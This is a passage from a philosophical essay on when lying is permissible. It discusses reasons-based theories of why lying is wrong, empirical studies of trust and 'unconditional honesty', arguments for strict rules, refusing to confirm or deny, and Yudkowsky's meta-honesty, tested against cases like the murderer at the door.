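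This theory explains the easy cases differently. The murderer presumably wants a true answer, so the householder's lie does him a little harm, and the reason against lying is outweighed rather than cancelled. The same goes for the player of France in Diplomacy, who badly wants to know whether his neighbour is about to attack. The reason lapses only if the hearer has no desire to avoid the false belief, like a patient who really would rather believe something false. Fehige and Wessels accept that people can lack this desire. But they also sketch an argument, which they don't defend, that nobody can hold a false belief without desiring not to hold it. If that argument were sound, their reason would apply to every successful lie.

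Väyrynen can reply that people who disagree about exceptions should be arguing about B. When two people working from a list of exceptions disagree about the dying woman, each can only ask for another clause. If they have theories of why lying is wrong, they can test those theories on other cases, such as the secret lie or the player with the invented tragedies, and one of them may change her mind.

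The clearest cases do little to show which theory is right. Almost everybody would lie to the murderer and allow the bluff in Diplomacy, but all three theories can permit both. The theories give different answers about the applicant and the widow, where people's judgements are least certain. The method therefore gives firm answers mostly where people already had them, though this objection doesn't refute it.

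### More than one reason

Perhaps several theories are right at once. A lie to a patient might be wrong because her doctor owes her the truth, and a lie in an advertisement because it makes people distrust advertisements. But a hedged principle refers to only one basis. Väyrynen discusses a similar worry about promises. Some might bind because it is irrational to abandon one's own commitments without good reason, and others because the other person has a right to what was promised. He answers that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis.

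If the same is true of lying, the list has returned as a list of reasons. It could be much shorter than a list of exceptions, and its entries would combine in a simple way. With three bases, being a lie counts against a statement if

B₁ or B₂ or B₃

is present, so the reason is cancelled only if all three are absent. Each basis that someone adds leaves fewer lies with nothing against them. Anyone who accepts both the trust theory and the owed-truth theory has to say that the doctor's secret lie still counts against him, since he owes the woman the truth. The bluff in Diplomacy passes both tests. If she also accepts the theory about desires, even the bluff has something against it.

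A list of three reasons would be manageable, but no one has shown that three is enough, and Väyrynen allows that a reason can itself have exceptions. Suppose lying is wrong because it undermines the hearer's autonomy. Someone might still deserve to be deceived, and explaining why would require a deeper reason. If the explanations end in a reason without exceptions, the method works. Otherwise, the problem of listing exceptions recurs for the reasons themselves.

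The reasons against lying apply to more than lies. Mary's true remark about Valentino's illness betrayed John's trust as much as a lie would have. If lies are wrong because they betray trust, a rule against betrayal might seem to make a separate rule against lying unnecessary. Väyrynen replies that lying can still be a derivative reason against a statement, because it is a way of betraying someone. In the same way, wasting another year in a dull town is a reason not to move back there, but only because it would be bad for you.

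This saves the rule against lying but makes it less important. Looking for the reason behind the rule also helps us judge true statements that mislead. On the owed-truth theory, Mary owed John an honest answer, but Athanasius did not owe his pursuers one.

### Judgement and competing duties

People have to use moral judgement to apply the phrase "owed the truth". The philosopher Alan Goldman argues that principles containing such phrases can't settle moral disagreements, because people might as well reason directly about cases. Väyrynen answers that non-moral wording doesn't guarantee agreement, as Hart's rule about vehicles in the park shows. Moral wording doesn't always cause disputes either, since hardly anyone denies that it is wrong to torture the innocent for no gain.

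He is right about that, but the phrase has to mean more than "it would be wrong to lie to her". Otherwise the owed-truth theory amounts to the claim that lying is wrong when it is wrong. An owed-truth theorist can avoid this by explaining what makes the truth owed. She might say that a hearer is owed the truth when she has asked a sincere question about her own affairs, has not agreed to be deceived, and will not use the answer to wrong anyone. That would settle the cases of the murderer and the bluff, but not the applicant's, because she and the employer can both claim that her dismissal is their affair.

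The trust theory has the opposite problem. Its terms are mostly factual, and a researcher could in principle measure how much people trust one another. But nobody can measure what a single lie does to that trust, so a person deciding whether to lie still has to guess.

Suppose the doctor is convinced he owes the dying woman the truth. He then knows there is a reason against lying to her, but not whether her peace of mind outweighs it. The trust theory helps slightly more, since the reason grows stronger as the likely damage to trust increases. But it still gives him no way to compare that damage with her distress.

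Knowing why lying is wrong can therefore reveal when that reason is cancelled, but not, by itself, when something else outweighs it. The librarian needs to know only the reason for silence to see that she may chat after closing time. To see that she may shout "Fire!", she also needs to know that fires are dangerous.

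## Why follow a simple rule that is sometimes wrong

A doctor who knows why lying is wrong still has to weigh that reason against his patient's distress, and he may weigh it badly. He might do better to follow a short rule such as "never lie to a patient", even if it gives the wrong answer for some patients. A short rule lets patients rely on what he tells them, and it stops him from judging his own exceptions too kindly. It is also easier to teach and remember, and it makes his conduct easier to predict. Not all of these advantages support a rule as strict as "never".

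### What hearers gain

Suppose that 70 per cent of the manuscripts an editor reads are good, and that she always praises the good ones. If she also praises a fraction e of the bad ones, the chance that a manuscript she has praised is good is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3e)

| Share of bad work she praises | Praises per 100 manuscripts | False praises | Chance that praised work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 100% |
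| 10% | 73 | 3 | about 96% |
| 50% | 85 | 15 | about 82% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70% |

In the last row, her praise gives a writer no information, because he could have put his chances at 70 per cent without ever meeting her.

Her lies also harm the writers she tells the truth to. When she praises half of the bad work, 70 of the 85 writers she praises have written something good, but none of them can be sure of it. This is a small example of the damage to trust that worried Mill.

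An occasional lie does little harm here. A writer who is 96 per cent sure of his book can safely show it to his friends, though he might want to be surer before giving up his job. The harm is greater where good work is rare. If only 30 per cent of manuscripts were good and the editor praised half of the bad ones, only 46 per cent of the manuscripts she praised would be good.

Honest editors also suffer if writers can't tell them from editors who give false praise. Suppose half the editors never give false praise, while the other half give it to half of the bad work. A writer who doesn't know which kind of editor he has can be only about 90 per cent sure that his book is good when it is praised. So an editor gets the full benefit of never lying only if people know that she never lies.

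But hearers can also rely on a rule with exceptions if they can recognise the exceptions. Suppose the editor praises bad books only after they are printed, and everyone knows this. Her praise for an unprinted manuscript is still completely reliable, though an author may learn nothing from her praise for a printed book. The advantage of a rule against ever praising bad books is that the author doesn't have to work out whether an exception applies.

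### Trust in a person's word and in her good will

The calculation measures only whether people can believe the editor, which Emma Levine calls integrity-based trust. People may also want to know whether the editor wishes them well, which Levine calls benevolence-based trust, and a kind lie can be evidence that she does. In Chicago Booth's *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust*, Levine says a lie that spares someone unnecessary harm can increase benevolence-based trust, but every lie damages integrity-based trust.

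Levine's interest in the subject began with her own wedding. Her grandfather insisted on inviting his friends, whom she didn't know, and her mother promised that they would not be invited. After the wedding, presents arrived from strangers. Her mother had secretly photocopied the invitations and sent them to the grandfather's friends, none of whom came. Levine was amused, since everyone had got what they wanted. A daughter in her position could reasonably trust her mother's intentions as much as before and still be slower to believe her next assurance.

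A lie can raise one kind of trust and lower the other because it is evidence about two different things. A novelist who discovers that his editor praised a bad book to comfort him learns that she cares about his feelings. He also learns that her e is greater than zero, so he has to discount her praise for his next book. This explains why kind liars in Levine's earlier money games gained one kind of trust and lost the other.

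The good will gained from a lie depends on whether the lie really helps. Levine considers it paternalistic to praise a poor talk if the speaker could have used criticism to improve the next one. A strict rule prevents such lies, but it also rules out well-judged lies that can earn trust.

### Why people admire those who don't ask first

Jensen and colleagues, who include Levine, found that people preferred *unconditional honesty*, which means telling the truth without finding out how it will affect the hearer. The researchers were surprised by this. They had expected people to prefer a speaker who finds out whether the truth would hurt before deciding what to say, which would fit with most people's approval of some lies.

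One of their experiments used the colleague in the bad suit. Some of the 199 participants judged two versions of the case, one in which he could change his suit and one in which he couldn't. Of these participants, 44 per cent answered the two differently, so they evidently thought it mattered whether he could change. Other participants did not know whether he had another suit, and could recommend telling the truth, lying, or finding out first. Only 29 per cent chose to find out, while 58 per cent chose to tell the truth.

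Jensen and colleagues then tested whether people also trust such speakers more. In their game, a player flips a coin and reports the result, and the report determines whether a partner gains or loses a dollar. The truth is as likely to hurt the partner as to help. The player can report at once or look at the payments first. In one study, 240 participants learned about a player who had either reported honestly without looking or chosen to look. They rated the player who didn't look as slightly more moral (4.37 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). They also relied more on that player's advice when guessing how much money was in a jar.

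The explanation seems to be that people fear harmful lies. Someone who looks may tell a helpful lie or a harmful one, and people mind the harmful one much more. To test this, Jensen and colleagues ran a version with 770 participants in which some players who looked had committed beforehand to making whichever report would pay their partner $5, so they might lie but never harmfully.

| | Didn't look | Looked |
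|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 5.41 | 4.69 |
| Commitment to help | 5.34 | 5.34 |

The numbers are average ratings of the player's morality. The preference for unconditional honesty disappeared once people knew that looking could not lead to a harmful lie. More participants failed the comprehension questions when the game included a commitment, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive. Across 13 studies, people clearly preferred unconditional honesty when looking could lead to harm, and showed no reliable preference when it couldn't.

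Observers' fear was exaggerated, at least in this game. They put the chance that a player who looked would tell a harmful lie at about 25 per cent. Of the 78 real players who looked and found that the truth would help their partner, only one lied. But these players had no money to gain by lying. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the preference for a strict rule might weaken when a lie would do an enormous amount of good, such as saving someone from a murderer. So the experiments explain why people like a strict rule in ordinary uncertain cases, but give little support to Kant's verdict about the murderer.

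### Saying "never" and then lying

If people want assurance against harmful lies, they may reward someone just for professing a strict rule. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an imaginary politician, who either said it is never okay for a politician to lie, said it is sometimes okay, or gave no opinion. Participants then learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from. The table shows how likely the 564 participants were to vote for him, on a scale from 1 to 7.

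| His stance on lying | Before they learned of the lie | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Never okay" | 4.80 | 3.05 |
| "Sometimes okay" | 2.41 | 1.86 |
| None | 4.72 | 3.24 |

The candidate who had said "never" lost the most support, and participants considered him the most hypocritical. He still ended up well ahead of the candidate who had said "sometimes", whose words matched his conduct. But saying "never" gained him nothing over keeping quiet, so the result mostly reflects how much people disliked "sometimes".

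Other participants played a game for money in which they could rely on another player's message or pay to check it. They knew the other player's stance on lying and whether that player had told a kind lie or a selfish truth in an earlier game. They relied on 46 per cent of players who said that lying is never okay, 45 per cent of those who said "rarely" and 29 per cent of those who said "sometimes". The stance affected their decision more than the earlier conduct did. Conduct mattered a great deal when the earlier choice was between a selfish lie and a helpful truth. Participants then relied on 20 per cent of the liars and 60 per cent of the truth-tellers, but they still trusted players who said "never" more than those who said "sometimes".

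Saying "rarely" did about as well as saying "never" in both games. People apparently wanted a high standard but tolerated a few exceptions, which weakens the case for an absolute rule. The results also show what wins trust, which may differ from what deserves it. For example, the politician who said "sometimes" gave voters better information about himself than the one who said "never".

People seem to know that claiming to follow a strict rule makes others trust them more. In a laboratory sample of 154, 10 per cent privately thought that lying is never okay, but 29 per cent said they would take that position in public if they wanted people to trust them. Huppert and colleagues also surveyed American local officials, who predicted that voters would trust them more if they said lying is never okay and were then caught lying than if they had said from the start that it is sometimes okay. A speaker's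 claim to follow a strict rule is therefore weak evidence that she does. The editor's writers would need to check her praise against how their books turned out.

### People judge their own exceptions badly

A person might need a rule to protect her from her own poor judgement, even if nobody else knew she followed it. Alexander and Sherwin's *The deceptive nature of rules* gives the example of a law that requires drivers to stop at intersections. If the law only told drivers to be safe, they might not know how busy the other road was, or might give too much weight to their own hurry. Some might also be unwilling to take care unless they were sure that others would. A law that requires some pointless stops can still prevent more accidents than the drivers' own judgement would.

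Liars make similar mistakes. A person may misjudge how much the truth will hurt or help. Jensen and colleagues point out that she may also lie out of politeness, or to avoid an argument, and harm the hearer without meaning to. Or she may start by asking what would be best for the hearer, notice that a lie would suit her very well, and find the lie hard to resist.

Someone who judges each case needs good judgement to make fewer mistakes than she would by following a simple rule. Suppose that lying is right on 5 occasions in every 100. Someone who never lies will make 5 mistakes. A woman who judges each case recognises 4 of the 5 justified lies, but she also talks herself into 10 unjustified ones, so she makes 11 mistakes. If she still missed one justified lie, she would have to tell fewer than 4 unjustified ones to do better than the rule.

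The result changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If failing to tell a justified lie is ten times as bad as telling an unjustified one, she loses 50 points by following the rule and only 20 by using her judgement. The argument from bias is therefore strongest for everyday lies, where little depends on any one case and excuses are easy to find. It is much weaker for a householder facing a murderer, because the householder gains no convenience from lying and is unlikely to be imagining the danger.

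### Long rules are hard to teach and remember

The philosopher Brad Hooker points out in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (1999) that parents tell children "lying is bad", not just that a particular lie is bad. Children welcome this, he thinks, because they want to know what kinds of act will anger the bigger people around them. A child could not easily apply a list of eight situations in which lying is acceptable, especially if one is that the hearer is "emotionally fragile".

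Adults can manage longer rules, but with more effort. In the comments on *Just Make a New Rule!*, a blog post about how groups should govern themselves, one commenter says that people have to remember all the relevant rules and work out how they interact. Another adds that the burden of following rules can grow faster than their number, while each new rule tends to do less good than the last. Ross's seven duties already form 21 pairs that might conflict. At some point another exception does more harm by confusing people than good by preventing mistakes, even if the exception is correct.

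The post itself defends adding rules. It responds to people who think written rules can never work because a clever opponent will always find something harmful that they don't forbid. Those people conclude that someone in authority needs the power to judge each case. The post argues that most people are not opponents. Paint manufacturers, for example, used lead because it was convenient, and they stopped when the United States banned it in 1978. Some also used mercury until that was banned in 1991. Two rules were enough because nobody was trying to poison the public. Income tax is different, because people dislike paying it and look for ways around every new rule.

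People obey some rules against lying and look for ways around others. If a hospital forbids nurses to give patients false test results, most nurses will comply because they had no wish to deceive anyone. Job applicants are more like taxpayers looking for loopholes. If employers punished every false statement about a previous job, many applicants would switch to true statements that mislead, and employers would need another rule for those.

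One commenter doubts that adding rules works even in an internet forum. Suppose the moderators forbid members to call each other morons. Bella calls Carl an idiot, so they forbid that too, and Carl moves on to "numbskull". Eventually they forbid "child" as an insult, and then another member posts a photograph of his husband and their children. The moderators could replace the list with "no insults", which is short and covers everything, but then they would have to judge what counts as an insult. Adding rules as they go doesn't fully avoid the problem, because either the first person to use a new insult goes unpunished or the moderators punish someone for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

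Giving people discretion keeps the rules short, but it brings back the problem of bias. A nurse who may lie to the widow whenever she judges it best will sometimes lie because the conversation is tiring. The hospital could let her lie only if a colleague with nothing to gain agrees. This would remove some of the bias without a written rule for every case, but it wouldn't help when the widow wants an answer at once.

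### Whether others can predict what a person will do

Hooker's main argument against particularism is that people who live by it are hard to rely on. He imagines a farmer, Patty, who asks a neighbour to help with her harvest this week and promises to help with his next month. Each will go bankrupt without the other's help. No court will enforce the promise, and Patty doesn't need to worry about her reputation. The neighbour knows only that she is a particularist and always does what she thinks is right.

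Patty is a particularist, so she thinks that any fact might stop a promise from counting. Next month, she may sincerely conclude that her promise gives her no reason to help her neighbour. Hooker thinks the neighbour would therefore be foolish to make the deal, and without it both farmers would lose their crops.

He compares her with Gerry, who accepts a list of duties like Ross's. Gerry thinks that a promise always counts unless it was immoral or someone obtained it by force or fraud. He would break a promise to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam, even though that might prevent more suffering. The neighbour can't predict exactly what Gerry will do. A one-in-two risk to a friend would keep him away and a one-in-a-million risk would not, but the neighbour doesn't know how large the risk would have to be. Still, only a few kinds of fact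 could make Gerry break his word, and the neighbour can estimate how likely they are.

Someone who never breaks a promise would be even easier to predict. Hooker calls such a person "maximally trustworthy but not morally right". He thinks absolute rules are too implausible to accept despite this advantage, and he uses predictability only to choose between views that are otherwise about equally plausible. His argument therefore favours a short list of considerations that always count, but not "never lie" over Ross's list.

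An absolutist is "maximally trustworthy" only in the sense that people can believe what he says. The man hiding from the murderer also needs to rely on his friend to protect him, and he would be safer with Gerry than with Kant, who thought it wrong to lie even to the murderer.

Particularists could answer that real particularists are perfectly dependable. Hooker agrees that some of his best friends are dependable particularists, but he suspects that they don't live by the theory they profess. This reply is a little too convenient, since it lets him discount any reliable particularist. Dancy could also say that some reasons "arrive switched on", so Patty would normally treat her promise as binding. That would reassure the neighbour somewhat, though he still wouldn't know what might switch the reason off.

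A particularist might also say that an inconvenient theory can be true. Hooker agrees, and gives the example of a demon who punishes everyone for believing the truth about morality. But he thinks that one purpose of a shared morality is to help people cooperate, and that a view looks less attractive if knowing that others accepted it would make people much worse off. Hooker admits that someone who thinks morality has no such purpose can reject this argument. For that person, Patty's unreliability would be a good reason to avoid doing business with her, but not evidence that she is mistaken.

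### Rules that work best when people believe too much

All four arguments allow that a simple rule may sometimes be wrong. Alexander and Sherwin think this puts whoever makes the rule in an awkward position. They distinguish a *serious rule*, which people follow in every case it covers, from a *rule of thumb*, which is only advice. If a lawmaker announces that stopping at intersections is usually best, sensible drivers will ask whether it is best this time. Some will rightly drive on, but more may do so wrongly, and the law was supposed to prevent those mistakes.

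The lawmaker therefore has a reason to want drivers to believe that stopping is always right, which is false. Announcing the rule makes this belief a little less false, because driving on becomes more dangerous once other drivers expect everyone to stop. In the same way, a lie to a patient betrays her more if her hospital has promised that its doctors never lie. But breaking the rule would still be better in some cases, and the lawmaker would prefer people not to think about them.

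Such a policy is especially uncomfortable when the rule is about honesty, and it may not even succeed. According to the abstract of *Legal Rules and Social Reform* (Sherwin, 1999), neither deception nor punishment is fully effective at making people follow rules, so a legal system depends heavily on a habit of obedience. Rules that depart too far from what people already do and believe can disrupt this habit. For example, if a hospital forbade its staff to give patients insincere compliments, they might also take its rule about test results less seriously.

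Some consequentialists, who think that results ultimately justify moral rules, reply that nobody needs to be deceived. They separate what a rule requires from the reason for following it. A doctor can treat "never lie to a patient" as binding because he knows that his own calculations are less reliable than the rule, without believing that every lie is wrong in itself. If he finds this hard to keep in mind, he can act as though he believed it while knowing that he doesn't, much as some people keep the rituals of a religion without believing its doctrines.

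Alexander and Sherwin would object that a rational person who knows the rule is imperfect has to judge each case for himself. But his judgement can take his own record into account. The woman in the invented example thought a lie was justified on 14 occasions and was right on 4 of them. If she knew this, the next time a lie seemed justified she should conclude that it probably wasn't. She could follow the rule knowing why, and nobody would have lied to her about it.

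This argument for following the rule works only as long as a person can't tell her good exceptions from her bad ones. If a murderer asks her where his intended victim is hiding, she can be nearly certain that lying is better, and her record with everyday excuses gives her no reason to doubt it. If she understands why she follows the rule, she will therefore break it in this case. But she may come to feel just as certain about smaller lies. Psychologists would have to study whether people who know the real reason for a rule keep to it as well as people who think it is absolute, and the answer may differ from person to person.

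## Being honest about when one would lie

A woman who says "I never lie" but would lie to a murderer misinforms her friends about herself. If she says "I sometimes lie", they learn very little. She could instead tell them truthfully which kinds of situation she would lie in, and they could rely on her word in all the others. She can do this without a complete list of exceptions, by answering honestly when somebody asks whether she would lie in a given kind of situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed such a policy in *Meta-Honesty* (2018), after explaining what was wrong with a stricter rule he had grown up with.

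### Never saying anything false

In Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, wizards may keep the truth to themselves or tell it in subtle ways, but never say what is false. Yudkowsky's careful version of their code forbids a person from saying something she believes is literally false if people will probably go on thinking she believes it. It allows jokes, even ones that take ten seconds to become obvious. He thought that following the code makes a person easier to believe, and that checking every sentence helps her notice half-truths she has been telling herself.

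He had never recommended it to anyone, though, because it favours people who are quick with words. When somebody asks a man who feels dreadful how he is, he says "Getting along" if he is fluent, and the conversation moves on. A less fluent man says "Horribly", or stands there trying to think of something true.

Hearers may not want such care. In seven experiments that Yudkowsky cites, they often judged a kind lie more ethical than an omission, much as Levine's patients preferred false hope to silence. Yudkowsky would also lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic, so "never say anything false" didn't accurately describe his own rule.

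### Refusing to confirm or deny

People who don't want to lie can sometimes refuse to answer. Saying "I can neither confirm nor deny that" is called Glomarization, after the *Glomar Explorer*. Koningisor (2021), in *Secrecy Creep*, describes how the CIA found a sunken Soviet submarine in 1968 and built the ship, which was 600 feet long and had a giant claw, to raise it.

A refusal protects a secret only if the speaker also refuses when she has nothing to hide. In an example from *consistent glomarization*, a witness refuses to say whether she slept with a man in New York, refuses again about Chicago, and then answers "No" about Miami, which reveals that the other two answers are "Yes."

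*Glomarization FAQ* (2023) proposes refusing to answer any question if one of its possible answers would be worth concealing, whether or not that answer is true. Strictly followed, this policy would rule out ever telling anyone what one did today, since one possible answer is "I stole your car". The FAQ makes exceptions for practical reasons, and also suggests refusing at random. A man who robs a bank on 1 day in 100 could refuse to discuss 2 days in 100, including every day on which he robs one. When he refuses, the chance that he has just robbed a bank is then 50 per cent. If he refuses on 10 days in 100 instead, the chance falls to 10 per cent. That is too low for a jury to convict him, but a 10 per cent chance that a victim was hiding in a house would be enough for a murderer to search it.

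Yudkowsky thinks refusals work well for narrow subjects, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons, because listeners understand why the navy never answers. They fail for a question like "What were you doing last night?", which could touch on too many secrets. They also fail when the questioner has never heard of the speaker's policy and takes her refusal as a yes. *Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* says that someone who can't refuse consistently has to give up either privacy or honesty, and the householder can't give up the privacy of the man she is hiding.

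### The two parts of meta-honesty

Yudkowsky's proposal has one part about lying and another about describing when one would lie.

The first part is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person. Someone tempted to lie should ask whether she would publicly defend this as a situation where even unusually honest people should lie. The second part is that when somebody sincerely asks about her policy, she should try to describe frankly and accurately the circumstances in which she would lie. She may decline to answer, but she must not answer falsely.

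Yudkowsky warns, in capital letters, that being willing to admit to a policy of lying doesn't make the lies acceptable. A salesman who admits that he lies to customers satisfies the second part of the rule but fails the first.

To see what a hearer gains, suppose that out of 1,000 evenings a man spends 900 at home, 80 at the cinema, 19 on secret dates and one hiding a fugitive. (The cases are Yudkowsky's; the numbers are invented.) He has told his friends that he would lie to protect a fugitive, but not about a film or a date. If he had been on a secret date, he would decline to say where he was. So when he says "I stayed at home", he is either telling the truth, as he would be on 900 evenings, or hiding a fugitive, as he would be on one. His friend can be 99.9 per cent sure that he was at home. The chance that he was hiding a fugitive has risen only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 901.

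Yudkowsky accepts that a lie about the fugitive would still deceive the friend, who won't have every exception in mind during a casual chat. He therefore wants the liar to be able to defend the lie even to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty.

Yudkowsky asked himself whether he would lie to conceal that he had robbed a bank during a temporary mental breakdown. He thought he might conceal it, though he would first try refusing to answer or giving a technically true answer. He would tell the people whose dealings with him depended on his stability, give up certain positions of trust, and stop lying once people were openly asking. This honest answer would not fit neatly into a list of permitted lies, but a colleague can learn a good deal from it about what he takes into account.

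### The murderer asks about her policy

Months before the murderer knocks, a friend asks the householder whether she would ever lie to him. "Yes, if someone's life depended on a secret and refusing to answer would give it away," she says. "But I wouldn't lie about whether I liked your novel." The friend now has a useful idea of when she would lie, though she hasn't told him who is in her house.

Then the murderer arrives and asks whether his victim is inside. "No," she says, "he left an hour ago." He asked about a fact, not about her policy on lying, so only the first part of meta-honesty applies, and she could defend this lie to almost anyone.

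But suppose the murderer has heard of her code and asks, "Would you lie to me if he were here?" Her code doesn't let her say "Never", because that would be a lie about her policy. She could truthfully say "Yes", but then he would have no reason to believe her when she said the man had left. So she says, "I don't answer that sort of question from someone who is hunting a man."

This refusal is safe only if she would also refuse when hiding nobody. If householders who were hiding nobody answered freely, the murderer could search just the houses where he met a refusal. Yudkowsky therefore wants these householders to refuse as well, which means their houses may be searched to protect strangers.

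If the murderer persists, she can declare that she "irrevocably" worries about how he is using the code. This ends the conversation about her policy, and if he keeps asking, she may lie. So even the rule against lying about one's policy has an exception, though she has to announce it before using it. This is a little like Shiffrin's view that some settings suspend the presumption of sincerity, except that here the speaker suspends it by saying so.

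Meta-honesty may not save the hidden man from a murderer who understands it. In Yudkowsky's version, a Gestapo officer who knows the code listens to an elaborate evasion, compliments the speaker on being so quick with words, and orders his men to search the attic. If the speaker had sworn that he would never lie about this, the officer would have sent twice as many men, since no honest citizen who understood the code would have said that. Yudkowsky accepts this risk because he doubts that anyone will ever meet such an officer and wants one kind of statement that people can always trust.

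The scene also shows that verbal skill is still an advantage under meta-honesty. Yudkowsky suggests stock replies, such as "That question sounds too object-level", meaning too close to the particular facts. These might help a slower speaker, but she still has to recognise that a question is a trap.

### Bok's test of publicity

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a similar test for lies in her book *Lying* (1978). Fullinwider (2007), in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, explains that Bok begins with a strong presumption against lying. A lie works only because most people tell the truth, so the liar profits from a practice that she leaves others to maintain. Unless the liar thinks she is special, she should do her share by telling the truth too.

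Something can still override the presumption. A person who is tempted to lie should first ask herself:

- whether she has a truthful alternative
- what relationship she has with the person she would deceive
- what good and harm the lie would do
- what other arguments there are on each side
- how the lie would affect the general practice of truthfulness.

She then asks what other reasonable people would think of her reasons. She may guess their answers wrongly, so where possible she should consult friends, colleagues and people with very different commitments. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a version for counsellors, makes the first question decisive, so a counsellor who has a truthful alternative should take it.

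Bok wants outside opinions because liars too easily find good reasons for their lies, while the people they lie to hardly ever find any. One of her examples is a recruiter who invents rumours about candidates, such as that one doesn't get along with her colleagues, to see how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of this method, but she would surely object if she lost a promotion because of such a rumour. Fullinwider adds that her objection wouldn't settle whether the lie was justified, and the same must hold for the murderer's objection. A justified lie has to be acceptable to reasonable people who consider both the liar's position and the hearer's.

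Bok and Yudkowsky both require that a lie could be defended in public, but Bok doesn't require the liar to tell anyone her policy in advance. Fullinwider concedes that the liar usually can't consult anybody in time and has to rely on her own imagination, which Bok's test was meant to correct. Someone who answers questions about her policy can be corrected earlier. If a doctor tells his colleagues that he would lie to a dying patient, they can argue with him before he has such a patient.

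People can also agree in advance to a kind of lie without knowing when they will hear it. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books quotes Bok on President Lyndon Johnson, who campaigned in 1964 as the candidate of peace and began bombing Vietnam early the next year. She argued that deceiving the people for their own sake contradicts democracy unless they have given "genuine consent to deceit". A nursing home could ask for such consent by telling new residents in what situations its staff would lie. A woman in the early stages of dementia could then say whether she would later want a comforting answer about her husband. That would help her nurse more than any general rule, but it wouldn't help with a resident nobody had asked.

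A policy can be justified publicly and still stop working when people know about it, as happened with the editor who praised bad books once they were in print.

### Davis on misleading without lying

Davis (2019), in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, objects that outright lies are the wrong thing to worry about because people seldom need them. He couldn't remember when he had last told one, but he thinks everyone constantly chooses which truths to tell for reasons other than informing the listener.

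Checking each sentence for literal truth doesn't prevent this, because the check is ambiguous. It could mean checking that a sentence is true as the audience will understand it, or only that it is true on some reading, which almost any sentence is. Davis expects that a person who has strong reasons to deceive but has promised herself not to lie will drift towards whatever form of deception her rule allows. She may become very good at it while taking pride in her honesty.

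Davis takes his example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy. He imagines the scientist who has to write the statement. Every test shows that the metal is better than steel. The scientist writes that a crack "may" appear after heavy use and that an unknown reaction "cannot be entirely discounted". After each sentence he asks himself whether it is literally true, and it always is. The public concludes that the metal is dangerous.

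This is a strong argument against the wizards' code but a weaker one against meta-honesty. An unusually honest scientist wouldn't write that statement, so the statement fails the first part of Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky's opening summary also covers situations in which a person would "lie or mislead", so the scientist would have to answer truthfully if someone asked whether he would slant a report to please his director. The fuller wording later in the essay mentions only lying. But readers of a technical report are unlikely to ask, and if nobody does, the scientist can follow the second part perfectly.

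Davis also argues that a rule against lying is most useful between enemies. Friends usually benefit from telling each other the truth, whereas an enemy limited to selected truths can do less damage than one who may invent things. Exceptions for enemies therefore weaken the rule where it matters most. Defenders of these exceptions must reply that they are narrow. Hardly anyone would publicly defend lying about a business rival, and a murderer at the door is a very unusual enemy. Davis admits that he has no better theory of honesty.

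### Whether the two parts belong together

When Ben Pace reviewed *Meta-Honesty* in 2019, a commenter pointed out that its two parts are separate. Someone could be completely honest about when they would lie and still lie far too often. Pace had thought the same while writing, but decided that meta-honesty is better understood as one form of extreme honesty. On his view, someone who lies freely and admits it isn't practising any kind of honesty.

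Pace may be right about what Yudkowsky meant, but the parts serve different purposes. A frank liar lies when he shouldn't, but unlike a secret liar, he tells his hearers accurately how far to trust him. A nurse might lie only when she should, but always refuse to discuss when she would lie. Her lies would be justified, but residents' families couldn't tell which of her statements to rely on.

Pace mainly worried that people would misunderstand the idea. On first reading, he took it to mean that one could lie as long as one was open about it, and he and his friends needed several readings to understand it. He expected that if someone announced "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest", the others in the room would conclude that nobody there had to be honest any more. He also imagined two people quarrelling over whether a refusal was a proper use of the code or an evasion. His remedy was to let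 anyone invited to talk under the code ask the other person to drop the word "meta-honesty" and say exactly what they mean.

### Answers that leave cases out

Nobody can foresee every situation, so even a sincere account of when one would lie is incomplete. In *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (2025), the writer reports finding it hard to predict what they would do in strange hypothetical cases, perhaps many years ahead. It is easy to say "I'd never lie about that" until one has done the thing in question. When asked something like "Would you tell me if you secretly hated me?", the writer usually said that it depended on the details and asked for more, until the questioner got bored.

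The householder may sincerely say that she would never lie to her sister, and then lie to her when the sister's violent husband is listening on the line. She predicted her own behavior wrongly, but she believed what she said, so she kept the rule against lying about when she would lie. Meta-honesty can therefore work without a complete list of exceptions, because it requires her to be sincere about them, not to know them all. Her sister, who relied on the prediction, still bears the consequences of the mistake.

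Questions can still reveal differences that nobody had noticed. Yudkowsky adopted the economist Robin Hanson's idea that people treat their own norms as obvious and assume everyone applies them the same way. MacIntyre's Americans, for example, agreed on the form of the rule but disagreed about what it covered. Two colleagues who discuss a few cases may discover that one of them thinks lying about a previous job is normal. They will still have to guess about the cases they didn't discuss, as McDowell would expect.

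In practice people seldom ask when someone would lie. The *Reflections* reports that in a little over four years, its writer could recall only one fairly important occasion when somebody seriously asked, and about four when someone clearly believed them more because of the policy. The writer valued these benefits at less than a thousand dollars, and gained more from no longer inventing excuses for being late or pretending to have heard of things. They don't recommend meta-honesty to most people, and suggest that writing down one's lies every day would probably do more good. This is one person's experience, in a circle where people already knew the idea.

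The second part can also come up by accident. The writer had a depressed friend who was convinced he would die alone, and felt a strong urge to tell him he wouldn't. The friend would then ask whether the writer really meant it. Answering "yes" would go beyond kind exaggeration, because it would be a claim about the writer's own honesty.

### Questions meant to uncover a secret

Asking someone when they would lie can help reveal what they have done. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Dumbledore suspects Harry Potter of helping with a prison breakout but begins by asking whether he would lie about robbing a bank. Harry gives a careful, general answer. Dumbledore then asks whether he would hide an innocent fugitive and lie about it, and Harry says at once that he would. When Dumbledore asks about the breakout itself, Harry will neither confirm nor deny his involvement. By then Dumbledore knows that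 a denial would have been weak evidence, and that Harry is the kind of person who might have done it.

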